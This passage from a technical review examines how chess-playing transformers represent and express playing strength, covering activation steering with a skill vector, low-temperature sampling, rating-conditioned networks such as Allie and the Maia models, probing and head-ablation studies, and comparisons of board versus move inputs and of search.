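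Karvonen attributes the small gain in ordinary games to the training data, where players have an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen considers higher than the models' strength. A model already trained to predict players stronger than itself gains little from being steered towards stronger play. The comparison is loose, because 1690 is a Lichess rating and the estimates of the models' strength use Stockfish's scale.

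*CHSM8* (2026) shows a similar limit by fine-tuning a chess transformer rated about 1890 separately on the games of 14 players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. Fine-tuning made the network match the moves of 13 of the players more often, but each model's strength stayed within 40 Elo points of the original, even when it learned from a much stronger player.

### How much the edits themselves prove

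Subtracting the vector gives weaker evidence than adding it, even though subtracting has a far larger effect in ordinary games. Almost any strong disturbance of a network will make it play worse, so a random vector of the same length might also lower the win rate. Karvonen required the edited models to make legal moves more than 98% of the time, which rules out a complete breakdown. But if errors were independent, a model with a 98% rate would have only a 45% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row. The paper doesn't give the legal-move rate for each setting or test a random vector.

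A random disturbance is much less likely to improve a network's play than to worsen it, so the gain after random starts is the best evidence that the vector is related to playing strength.

The results are also the best Karvonen got after trying different layers and scales. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes an effect look larger than it is. With 5,000 games, the standard error of a win rate near 70% is at most 0.65 points. If Karvonen had tried 20 settings that did nothing, the best would on average appear to add about 1.2 points. Karvonen doesn't say whether the final games were separate from those used to choose the settings. If they weren't, selection could explain much of the larger model's 2.7-point gain in ordinary games, but not the 26.5-point gain after random starts.

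The vector therefore makes the models play better after random starts, but this doesn't show that it works by raising an internal estimate of the players' strength. It might instead make their predictions more concentrated, or counteract some other effect of unfamiliar positions.

### Stronger play from sharper predictions

When a program picks the next token from a model's probabilities, the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the likely options:

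p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / sum over all options z of p(z)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, lowering τ to 0.5 changes them to about 46%, 36% and 18%. As τ approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding.

Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature alone can make a model outplay everyone in its training data. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, written in PGN with one character per token, as in Karvonen's work. Each model was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text included the moves and the result but no ratings.

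At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so the 1000 model was far stronger than the best players it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At τ = 1, it plays as well as the average player. With greedy decoding, it always plays the best move, which none of the ten players does reliably. But if five of the six make the same tempting mistake, greedy decoding picks that mistake every time.

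They also prove that this can't happen at τ = 1 in an idealised setting. If k players contribute equally to the data for every position, a perfect imitator f has the average of their move probabilities. Its expected reward R is then also an average:

R(f) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + ... + R(f_k)]

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator can't beat the best player. The proof assumes that the imitator weights all players equally in every position. Zhang and colleagues note that a model with unequal weights might exceed this limit. A model that estimates the players' strength from the game so far does weight them unequally, but it favours the players who seem most likely to have played that game, even if others are stronger, so after a blunder it gives more weight to players who blunder.

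To see where the improvement comes from, they took 100 games that the model limited to 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1. They compared the moves the model chose at low temperature with 100 moves sampled at τ = 1 in the same positions. The table shows Stockfish's evaluations of the moves.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
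| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Low temperature raises the average chance of winning by only 2.15 points per position, but in some positions it adds more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly by avoiding large errors in a small number of positions. Since a game contains dozens of moves, avoiding a few such errors can decide it.

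They think that the third model failed to exceed a rating of 1500 because its training data was less diverse. They measured diversity by how widely the players' moves spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The spread was largest for games by players rated up to 1000 and smallest for those by players rated up to 1500. This fits the explanation, but most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where blunders often decide games.

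Another explanation is that 1500 is close to the highest rating this network can reach with this training, whatever the rating limit on the training games. The two weaker datasets led to about the same strength, as such a ceiling would produce. Training a larger network on the games up to 1500 would test this. The comparison with human players is also indirect. The models' ratings come from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels from games against other programs.

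The theory treats each move as one choice, but these models choose one character at a time. If three knight moves have probabilities of 20% each and a bishop move has 40%, greedy decoding starts with N because the knight moves total 60%, even though the bishop move is the most likely single move. So the vote is partly about which kind of piece to move.

These results raise the possibility that adding the skill vector works like lowering the sampling temperature. Strong players may agree more often on the best move, so activations from their games might produce more concentrated predictions. Adding the vector would then make the model pick its most likely move more often, without changing which move that is. Subtracting it would spread out the predictions and cause more blunders.

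Greedy decoding would separate the two explanations. Sharpening predictions doesn't change which token is most likely, so a vector that only sharpens them would have no effect on a greedy model. Karvonen doesn't state the temperature used in the games against Stockfish. If those games already used greedy decoding, sharpening couldn't explain the gain. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) has since used greedy decoding in matches between Karvonen's largest model and Stockfish, so repeating the skill test this way would be straightforward. Another test would be to lower the unedited model's temperature in games with random starts. If that raised its win rate from 17% to about 43%, sharpening could explain most of the gain from the skill vector.

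### Stronger play from more familiar activations

The other alternative is that random starts, which are unlike the training data, may push the activations into a region where the network's later layers work badly, and the skill vector may happen to push them back. It might do so because the difference between strong and weak games includes a direction for orderly positions. The model would then recover some of its strength without using any estimate of the players' skill.

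The skill vector comes only from normal human games, so it wasn't fitted to random starts. This makes the recovery more impressive, but "strong players" and "familiar positions" could still overlap in the activations. Researchers could compute a second vector from the difference between normal games and games with random starts, then remove its component along the skill vector. If the remainder restored as much strength as the skill vector, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

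An even more informative test would keep the board the same and change only the history. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8, the pieces are back where they started, so the position is no harder to play. If these moves lower the model's estimate of the players' skill, it should play worse than from the normal start, and steering with the skill vector should remove the difference. A more realistic test would use positions that weak players reached by wasting moves and strong players reached directly. Both tests would avoid the strange piece arrangements of random starts, although the move sequences would still be somewhat unusual.

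The model may also lose strength during a game for the reason Karvonen gives, which is that its own moves become part of the text it reads. After a blunder, the record looks more like a weak player's game, so the model may predict more weak moves. The moves of Stockfish at level 0 could have the same effect. Running the rating probe after every move would show whether the estimated rating falls after a blunder and whether worse moves follow. The skill vector would prevent this decline if it keeps the estimated rating high.

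*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* gives two possible reasons why the vector restores only half of the lost strength. The models may struggle to generalise to unusual games, or a better edit might recover more. Balogh and Jelasity's attacks support the first, since a similar model made many more errors after random openings. A model whose internal board has a rook on the wrong square can't use that rook well, however high its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen didn't report how accurate the board probes are after random starts. If they make more errors there, part of the loss comes from the model's representation of the board and not from its estimate of skill.

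### Later tests of the same idea

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the skill vector on another move-text model by October 2026. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* repeated Karvonen's other edit, deleting pieces, on a second model, but the skill results still come from two networks trained on the same games.

The closest later test uses Maia-2, a network that takes the board and the players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) selected positions where Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. At the lowest ratings, it found the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant chess concepts raised this to 42.7%, while strengthening randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%. Karvonen's experiment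 lacks a comparable random control.

The result makes it more plausible that a network can have the information for a good move and still predict a bad one. But Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, and the selected positions are ones where it is known to play better when given a higher rating. A move-text model has to infer the rating from the game. After a random start, nobody knows in advance which of its bad moves come from imitating weak players and which come from misreading the position.

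## Models that are given the player's rating

Karvonen's models had to infer a player's strength from the earlier moves, and changing those moves usually changes the position too. Other chess networks receive the players' ratings as part of their input. A researcher can then change only the rating, keeping the position and the network's weights fixed, and see how the predicted move changes.

### Three ways to supply a rating

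Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters that reads a game as UCI moves, one token per move. It started from the weights of a GPT-2 model trained on English and then learned from 91 million fast games on Lichess. Two extra tokens before the first move give the players' ratings, so Allie is not a pure move-text model. For a player rated k, the token is:

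e = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

The weak and strong vectors are learned in training and represent ratings of 500 and 3000. For k = 1500, the weak vector's weight γ is 0.6, so the token is 60% weak and 40% strong. Each additional 100 points shifts 4% of the weight to the strong vector. If every rating had its own token, the network would have had few games to learn each one from, and the input would not have indicated that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same.

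Allie's top move was legal in 100% of the positions from Lichess games and 99.9% of those from random games. In the random-game positions where the king was in check, the share was 96.6%. Check is therefore still a weak point, as it was for Toshniwal and colleagues' models, although Allie, unlike those models, was free to move any piece.

The Maia networks, which also predict human moves, take the board as input. The original Maia consisted of nine separate networks, each trained on players in a different rating range. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced them with one network that has a learned vector for each of 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They chose categories because players' behaviour doesn't change linearly with rating. Maia-2 first computes features of the board without using the ratings. Two transformer blocks then combine these features,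 and the ratings enter through the attention queries:

new query = old query + (player's vector, opponent's vector) × W

The queries determine which features attention draws on, so a different rating can change how Maia-2 combines the board features, but not the features it starts from.

Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), returns to representing each rating as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors, here for ratings of 0 and 5000. Its input has one token for each of the 64 squares, and each token includes both players' rating vectors. Monroe and colleagues note that a single number per rating would have given the network the same representational capacity.

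### Matching human moves and human strength

The table shows how often each network's top prediction was the move that the player made, on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Network | Input besides the ratings | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | Current board and seven earlier ones | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, smallest | Current board and seven earlier ones | 5 million | 55.4% |
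| Allie | All moves so far | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | Current board | 23 million | 52.0% |

Maia-2 is at a disadvantage here because it was trained on slower games. On a test set closer to its training data, it matched 53.25% of moves. No network could reach 100%, since a player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

Monroe and colleagues also trained the smallest Maia-3 without the earlier boards, and its accuracy fell to 54.0%. The earlier boards helped most with weak players' moves. The researchers suggest that these boards provide information about the player. Since the network already has the rating, this would have to be something the rating leaves out. But the earlier boards also show the opponent's last move and any plan in progress, which could account for some of the gain.

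A model can predict the moves of 2500-rated players fairly well without playing as well as they do. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie's strength in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows the strength implied by Allie's results against players at both ends of the rating scale. The average error is the gap between Allie's measured strength and its opponents' ratings, averaged over the whole scale.

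| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating set to the opponent's, moves sampled | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Rating always set to 2500, most likely move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Rating set to the opponent's, with search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie's strength follows the requested rating up to about 2100 and then levels off. At a setting of 2500, it falls 364 points short. Always choosing the most likely move recovers only 124 of these points, so random sampling isn't the main problem. Adding a search that goes further in positions where Allie predicts a person would think longer closes the gap at high ratings. This suggests that strong play requires some calculation that a single pass through the network doesn't do, even when the input specifies a higher rating.

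Search raised the share of matched moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but added almost 400 points of strength against the strongest players. The share of matched moves is therefore a poor measure of whether a network plays at the requested level.

The evidence for Maia-2 comes from its move predictions, not from games played at different rating settings. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. This criterion is strict, since one small reversal excludes a position. Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's top move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

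Monroe and colleagues broke down Maia-3's move-matching accuracy by player rating. *UniMaia* (2026) does the same for a model that takes the rating in an English prompt, and finds that accuracy generally rises with the player's rating because stronger players are more consistent. Neither result shows how well the model plays at a given rating setting.

### Whether a low rating hides the better move

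When Maia-2 is given a low rating and predicts a blunder, it may have failed to detect the problem on the board, or it may have detected the problem and predicted the blunder anyway. Jiao and colleagues examined this in 1.15 million positions where a higher rating changes Maia-2's predicted move from a blunder to the best move.

Linear probes, trained on the activations after each of Maia-2's transformer blocks, tested for 172 facts about the board. Most of these facts concern a single square, such as whether a piece there has more attackers than defenders. Others concern forks, pins and dangers to the king. The probes were right about 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating given to the model. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So at a low rating, Maia-2 still represents the threats that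 it fails to respond to when it blunders.

Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. The model computes its board features before the ratings enter, and the residual stream carries them through both blocks. Training the same probes on the original features would show how much of the 96% was present before the ratings entered.

The probes also test facts about the board, not judgments about moves. In Tang and colleagues' own probes of Maia-2, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read at higher ratings, while simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, were equally easy to read at every rating. A low rating setting may therefore weaken the network's assessment of who is better while preserving its representation of what is on the board.

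Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2's activations contain enough information to find the better move. They retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into move probabilities. They trained a separate final layer for each of 71 board facts and tested it on new positions. The table shows how often Maia-2 then found the best move.

| Ratings | Original network | Final layer retrained |
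|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

Training the final layer only on activations from the highest rating still gave 80.0% in the lowest group. The activations at low and high ratings must therefore be similar enough for one readout to work on both. The earlier experiment, which strengthened selected features, had a smaller effect but didn't require retraining.

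The 82.8% probably overstates how close the original network was to the better move. Jiao and colleagues trained each final layer only on positions where the best move responds to one particular fact. If the fact is an underdefended enemy piece on e5, for example, the best move captures it, so the new layer can get much of the answer by learning to favor captures on e5. Consistent with this, the retrained layers did worse than the original network on positions chosen for other facts, except at the lowest ratings. Training a single layer on all 71 kinds of position would be a fairer test, because that layer would have to identify which threat matters.

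In these positions, then, Maia-2 given a low rating still represents the relevant threat, and its activations contain much of the information needed to find the better move. It is less certain whether the network also represents that move as a good one. The probabilities it assigns to moves could help to answer this. If the best move is usually a close second at the lowest rating, the network already comes close to choosing it, but if the move ranks tenth, much of the ability to find it comes from the retrained layer.

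### Which layers matter at different ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for the parts of Maia-3 that a higher rating brings into use. The experiments used the version with 23 million parameters, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured the change in the score that the network gives a particular move. Repeating this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings, from 700 to 2500, gave an average depth for the heads' effects:

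average depth = sum of (layer number × effect of its heads) / total effect of all heads

If the heads in layers 2 and 4 each account for half of the effect, the average depth is 3. If a tenth of the total effect then moves from layer 2 to layer 7, the average rises to 3.5.

Litman mainly studied forks that attack the king and queen at once. The table shows how many layers deeper the average was at a rating of 2500 than at 700. For comparison, it includes the network's preferred alternative to the fork and its most likely blunder.

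| Forking piece | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The average depth for forks rose at each of the 18 steps in rating. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position, shifts this large did not occur (p < 0.001). The fork figures come from positions where the network prefers the fork at every rating, so they don't reflect a change in its preferred move.

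Growing confidence can't explain the shift either, because the alternatives and blunders also move deeper, even though they become less likely as the rating rises. The shift also appears in a second measure, which doesn't involve removing heads. At higher ratings, the fork's score passes 75% of its final value later in the network.

A higher rating makes later heads more important for every kind of move Litman tested, especially forks. This shift isn't necessarily larger for harder tactics, since it was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves. For knight forks, two heads in later layers had four to eight times as much effect at 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them attends along the pattern of a knight's move. An early head that contributes to forks by all four pieces had roughly the same effect across ratings.

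In Litman's results, as in those for Maia-2, basic information remains available at low ratings while later processing changes. But the results don't show that Maia-3 computes a better move than the one it plays at low ratings, because in the main test it plays the fork at every rating. The method also leaves out the MLPs, and removing one attention head can have little effect if another performs the same function.

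The shift is also far from linear. Every 100 rating points move the input the same distance along the line, but almost half of the knight's shift occurs between 700 and 1000, a sixth of the range. Steps of the same size along a skill direction can therefore have effects of different sizes on the network.

### Style among equally strong players

A rating doesn't show how two equally strong players differ. *Mixture of Masters* studies such differences by fine-tuning a separate copy of Karvonen's largest model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Anish Giri. Each copy learned only from its own player's moves. Because the players' ratings average 2817, differences between the copies' preferences should reflect style more than strength.

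On games left out of training, a copy matched its own player's moves 1.7 percentage points more often, on average, than the other nine copies did. The advantage ranged from 3.9 points for Giri to slightly below zero for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, so the paper's claim that the advantage is consistent across players is a little too strong. The probability given to the moves played is a more sensitive measure, and on it nine of the ten copies ranked their own player first. This advantage was largest in the opening, where players repeat their favourite lines, but it persisted through the middlegame and endgame.

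The copies became much better at imitating their players than at playing like grandmasters. Against Stockfish at level 0, the original model scored 54.1% and the best copy 65.6%, a gain of about 84 Elo points. Depending on the player, 13 to 22% of the copies' games contained an illegal move, which counted as an immediate loss. When a program blocked illegal moves, the five strongest copies scored 11 to 15 percentage points more, so the scores without blocking partly measure how well the copies avoid illegal moves.

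The researchers then combined those five copies into one network, with a learned router that picks two of them at each of many points in the network. The combined network scored 15 points more than the original model. It also beat three control networks whose copies had learned from random portions of the same games, and its router relied much more heavily on two copies than theirs did. The researchers attribute both results to the players' styles.

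The controls show that dividing the games by player matters, but a player's games also share openings, time periods and opponents. Copies trained on random portions are likely to be very similar, so a router gains little by choosing between them. Dividing the games by opening instead would show whether players' identities add anything beyond their choice of openings.

Karvonen's skill vector could also mix style with strength. To check this, one could compute a similar vector from two groups of equally rated players with different styles and test whether adding it changes the win rate.

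### From a supplied rating to an inferred one

Allie and Maia-3 represent ratings as points on a straight line because they were designed that way. Training determined the line's two end points, but the ratings between them had to stay on the line. The models' success shows that this kind of input is workable, but it doesn't show that a network trained only on moves would represent players' strength the same way.

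Maia-2 offers a better test because training could place its 11 rating vectors anywhere. If they ended up in order of rating along a nearly straight line, this would suggest that the task itself favours that arrangement, although the network would still have received the ratings as labels.

Models given the player's rating show that one set of weights can produce both weak and strong moves, depending on a signal about the player. This makes Karvonen's explanation of the skill vector more plausible, but it doesn't show that Karvonen's models contain such a signal.

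Allie receives both the ratings and the moves, so it could connect the two cases. A researcher could give it a weak player's game labelled 2500, or a strong player's game labelled 1100, and compare its predictions with those for the correct labels. If the earlier moves still shifted the predictions towards the players' real strength, Allie would be inferring something about skill from those moves despite the label. As with the skill vector, the test should use positions that both weak and strong players reached.

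## Playing strength of models trained on moves and models trained on boards

The larger of Karvonen's two original models plays at about 1400 by the Elo formula. A transformer that reads the position from a FEN string has reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. The two networks also learned from different targets and played different opponents for their ratings, so the board input may not be the only reason for the gap.

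Chess networks differ in the input they receive, what they learn to predict, and whether a program uses them to search ahead during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained the FEN transformer on evaluations by Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, and both engines learn from games they play against themselves.

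| Network | Input | Learned from | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's models | Moves | Human games | No |
| Allie | Moves and ratings | Human games | Optional |
| Maia-3 | Current board, seven earlier ones and ratings | Human games | No |
| FEN transformer | Current board | Stockfish's evaluations | No |
| Leela | Current board and seven earlier ones | Self-play with search | Optional |

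### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues built their dataset, ChessBench, from 10 million Lichess games. They extracted every position, removed duplicates, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations for about 530 million positions, which would take a single copy of Stockfish roughly 24 years.

Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted these scores into a chance of winning:

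win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a win percentage of 59%, and three pawns to 75%. The network learns to predict which of 128 equal-width bins this percentage falls into, given a FEN string and one move. The largest version has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest expected win percentage.

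The program supplies the list of legal moves, so the network's strength is not evidence of whether it knows the rules. Without the list, its highest-scoring move is legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because it was never trained on illegal moves and its scores for them are arbitrary. A version trained to directly output Stockfish's best move chooses a legal one 99.5% of the time.

### Three prediction targets

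Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets for a network with 9 million parameters: the value of each move, as in the main model, the value of the position, and Stockfish's best move. The version trained on position values plays the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. The Elo figures in the table are relative to the version trained on Stockfish's best move.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Best move found | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
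|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The same games provide about 30 times as many training examples for the first target as for the others. When all three networks learned from 40 million examples, the first target's lead over position values disappeared, but both stayed about 250 points ahead of imitation. The researchers' main explanation for this gap is that a best-move label leaves out how good the other moves are. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would close most of it.

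Part of the gap may also come from how the programs choose moves. The imitating network runs once per move, while the other two each run about 30 times. The version that evaluates positions also looks one move ahead.

Karvonen's models also learned by imitation, from players much weaker than Stockfish. The choice of target alone could therefore lower their ratings by a few hundred points, whatever their input.

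How often positions repeat in the training data also seems to affect playing strength. In another of the paper's experiments, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9% when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games. A move-text model normally trains on whole games, so it sees the popular openings repeatedly. ChessBench avoids this by including each position only once.

### Strength against people, bots and engines

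The table shows results from a tournament between the programs, from Lichess games played mostly against bots, and from 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution. A policy network gives each move a probability, and a value network estimates the game's result from a position.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo, bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
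| FEN transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| FEN transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| FEN transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search steps | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
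| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also occur in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the transformer's accuracy. Still, it is 412 Elo points weaker than the Stockfish setting it was trained to imitate. It would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against that setting, according to the Elo formula.

Ruoss and colleagues call the Leela network convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a network from the same T82 series, with the same depth and width, as a transformer. The tournament therefore probably compares two transformers trained differently, and shows little about convolutional networks.

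The largest FEN transformer also played 174 games against people only and reached a rating of 2895, nearly 600 points above its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots resulted from a single blunder.

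The network also plays much worse from unfamiliar starting positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows, the smallest version's rating against bots dropped from 2054 to 1539.

### Playing without a record of the game

A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. A FEN string contains no earlier positions, so the transformer can't detect that a repetition is near. The researchers' program checks whether a move would complete a repetition and, if so, sets that move's value to 50%. The transformer still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

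The network also has a weakness in winning positions, because every forced checkmate has a value of 100% in the training data, however long it takes. In one game, the network could mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It has no record of the plan behind its last move, so it can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. When the top five moves all have values above 99%, the program therefore uses Stockfish to confirm this and to choose among them. The Lichess ratings thus reflect a small contribution from Stockfish's search.

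A model trained on moves has all the moves played so far in its input, so it could in principle detect repetitions and follow a plan, but next-move training doesn't guarantee that it learns to do either.

### How much search adds

AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate each new position. At every step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

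Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.5 and a position has had 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.22. Another move with Q = 0.05, P = 0.1 and 5 visits scores 0.30, so the search examines it next. In training, the network learns to predict how the visits spread over the moves, so its probabilities come to reflect some of what the search found.

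Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how much one self-trained network with 6.3 million parameters gains from search. The network played Stockfish 13, with a fixed limit on the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1658 |
| 100 | 2456 |
| 1,000 | 2925 |
| 10,000 | 3114 |
| 100,000 | 3251 |

The first hundred searches add about 800 points, and each tenfold increase after that adds less. In the tournament above, 400 search steps add 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. These gains are larger than the difference in strength between the smallest and largest FEN transformers, so models with different inputs have to be compared at the same amount of search.

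The FEN transformer doesn't search during play, but its training labels come from Stockfish's searches. For models trained on human games, the only search behind the training data is the players' own calculation.

### Position encodings and computation

Attention has no built-in information about token positions, so a transformer needs a position encoding. In text, nearby words usually matter most, but on a chessboard, a bishop on a1 can attack the opposite corner, h8. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares three encodings in networks that use one token per square, all trained on Leela's self-play games.

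The simplest encoding adds a learned vector to each square's token. The second adds a number to the attention between two squares, depending on how many rows and columns separate them. The third adds learned vectors for every pair of squares to the attention queries, keys and values. The networks predicted the engine's preferred move in 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.3% of positions, respectively. Doubling a network's size adds about 1.5 points, so replacing the simplest encoding with the third improved accuracy slightly more than doubling the size would.

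Monroe and colleagues later developed an encoding that changes with the board position. It compresses the whole board into a short vector and uses it to mix a set of learned attention patterns. For example, one attention head covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement near the end. In networks with about 4 million parameters, this encoding added 83 Elo points over the simplest one, and the row-and-column encoding added 40. A smaller network with the new encoding matched a network with the simplest encoding while using about 60% as much computation.

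The next table compares larger networks without search. The 2024 row comes from a separate set of games, but both studies fixed the FEN transformer's rating at 2299.

| Network and way of choosing a move | Operations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEN transformer, scores every legal move | 427 billion | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Chessformer (2024), one run | 12.8 billion | 2347 | 93.5% |
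| Leela Chessformer (2026), one run | 7.6 billion | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Leela Chessformer (2026), scores every legal move | 152 billion | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Leela convolutional network, one run | 12.5 billion | 2096 | 82.1% |

The 2026 network uses 56 times less computation per move than the FEN transformer, mostly because it runs once instead of once for each legal move, of which both studies assume about 20. A single run uses only 2.8 times less computation. The networks' training also differs, since the 2024 Chessformer learned from 500 million self-play games and ChessBench contains 10 million human games. The small networks that differ only in their encoding therefore allow a better comparison of the encodings than this table does.

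Monroe and colleagues also criticise the FEN transformer for using rotary embeddings, a position encoding that weakens attention between distant tokens. But Ruoss and colleagues write that they used learned position encodings, so this objection doesn't seem to apply.

Search reduces the advantage of the better network. Without search, the 2026 Chessformer is 278 rating points ahead of Leela's convolutional network. In full engines with equal thinking time, it leads by 105 to 112 points, based on 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela with Chessformer networks also beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11, a major engine tournament.

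### Comparing moves and boards directly

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, compared the two inputs. They trained two models with Karvonen's 50-million-parameter design for 200,000 steps each, one on PGN text with a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones, and the other on FEN strings without a mask. They also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on FEN strings, keeping its causal mask.

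Under a causal mask, the vector for a8, the first square in a FEN string, can't include information about the other squares. The model can combine information from the whole board only at the end of the string, where it starts to write its move.

| Model | Mask | Stockfish's best move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN, 50 million parameters | Causal | 40% | 2000, as White only |
| FEN, 50 million parameters | None | Over 60% | about 2680 |
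| FEN, Llama, 1.3 billion parameters | Causal | 58% | 2630 |

Junkin and Nathanson conclude that a causal model plays better when its input is the board rather than moves, even with the mask. They reason that a model given moves has to compute the board before it can choose a move, a step that a model given the board can skip.

The result fits this reasoning, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the input. The two small models also differ in their masks and training data. The PGN model learned from games in which full-strength Stockfish played White against engines rated from 1200 to 3100. It had to predict the weaker engines' moves too, while the FEN models learned only best moves. The Llama model is 26 times larger, had already trained on ordinary text, and received a list of the legal moves in its prompt. Each result comes from a single training run.

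Like Llama, the study's 140-million-parameter Pythia model read FEN strings with a causal mask, but it won games only against the six weakest of eleven Stockfish settings. Much of Llama's strength must therefore come from its size or earlier training rather than from the board input. The abstract says the study trained models with and without causal masks on both moves and boards, but the paper reports no unmasked model trained on moves.

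A fairer test would use the original games behind ChessBench to train two models with the same causal architecture to predict Stockfish's best move. One would read the moves leading to a position, and the other would read the position's FEN string. The gap in playing strength might be modest, since the larger transformers in *Chess-World-Model* learned to compute the board almost perfectly from moves. However, those transformers were trained with board labels, which a model trained only to predict the next move doesn't get.

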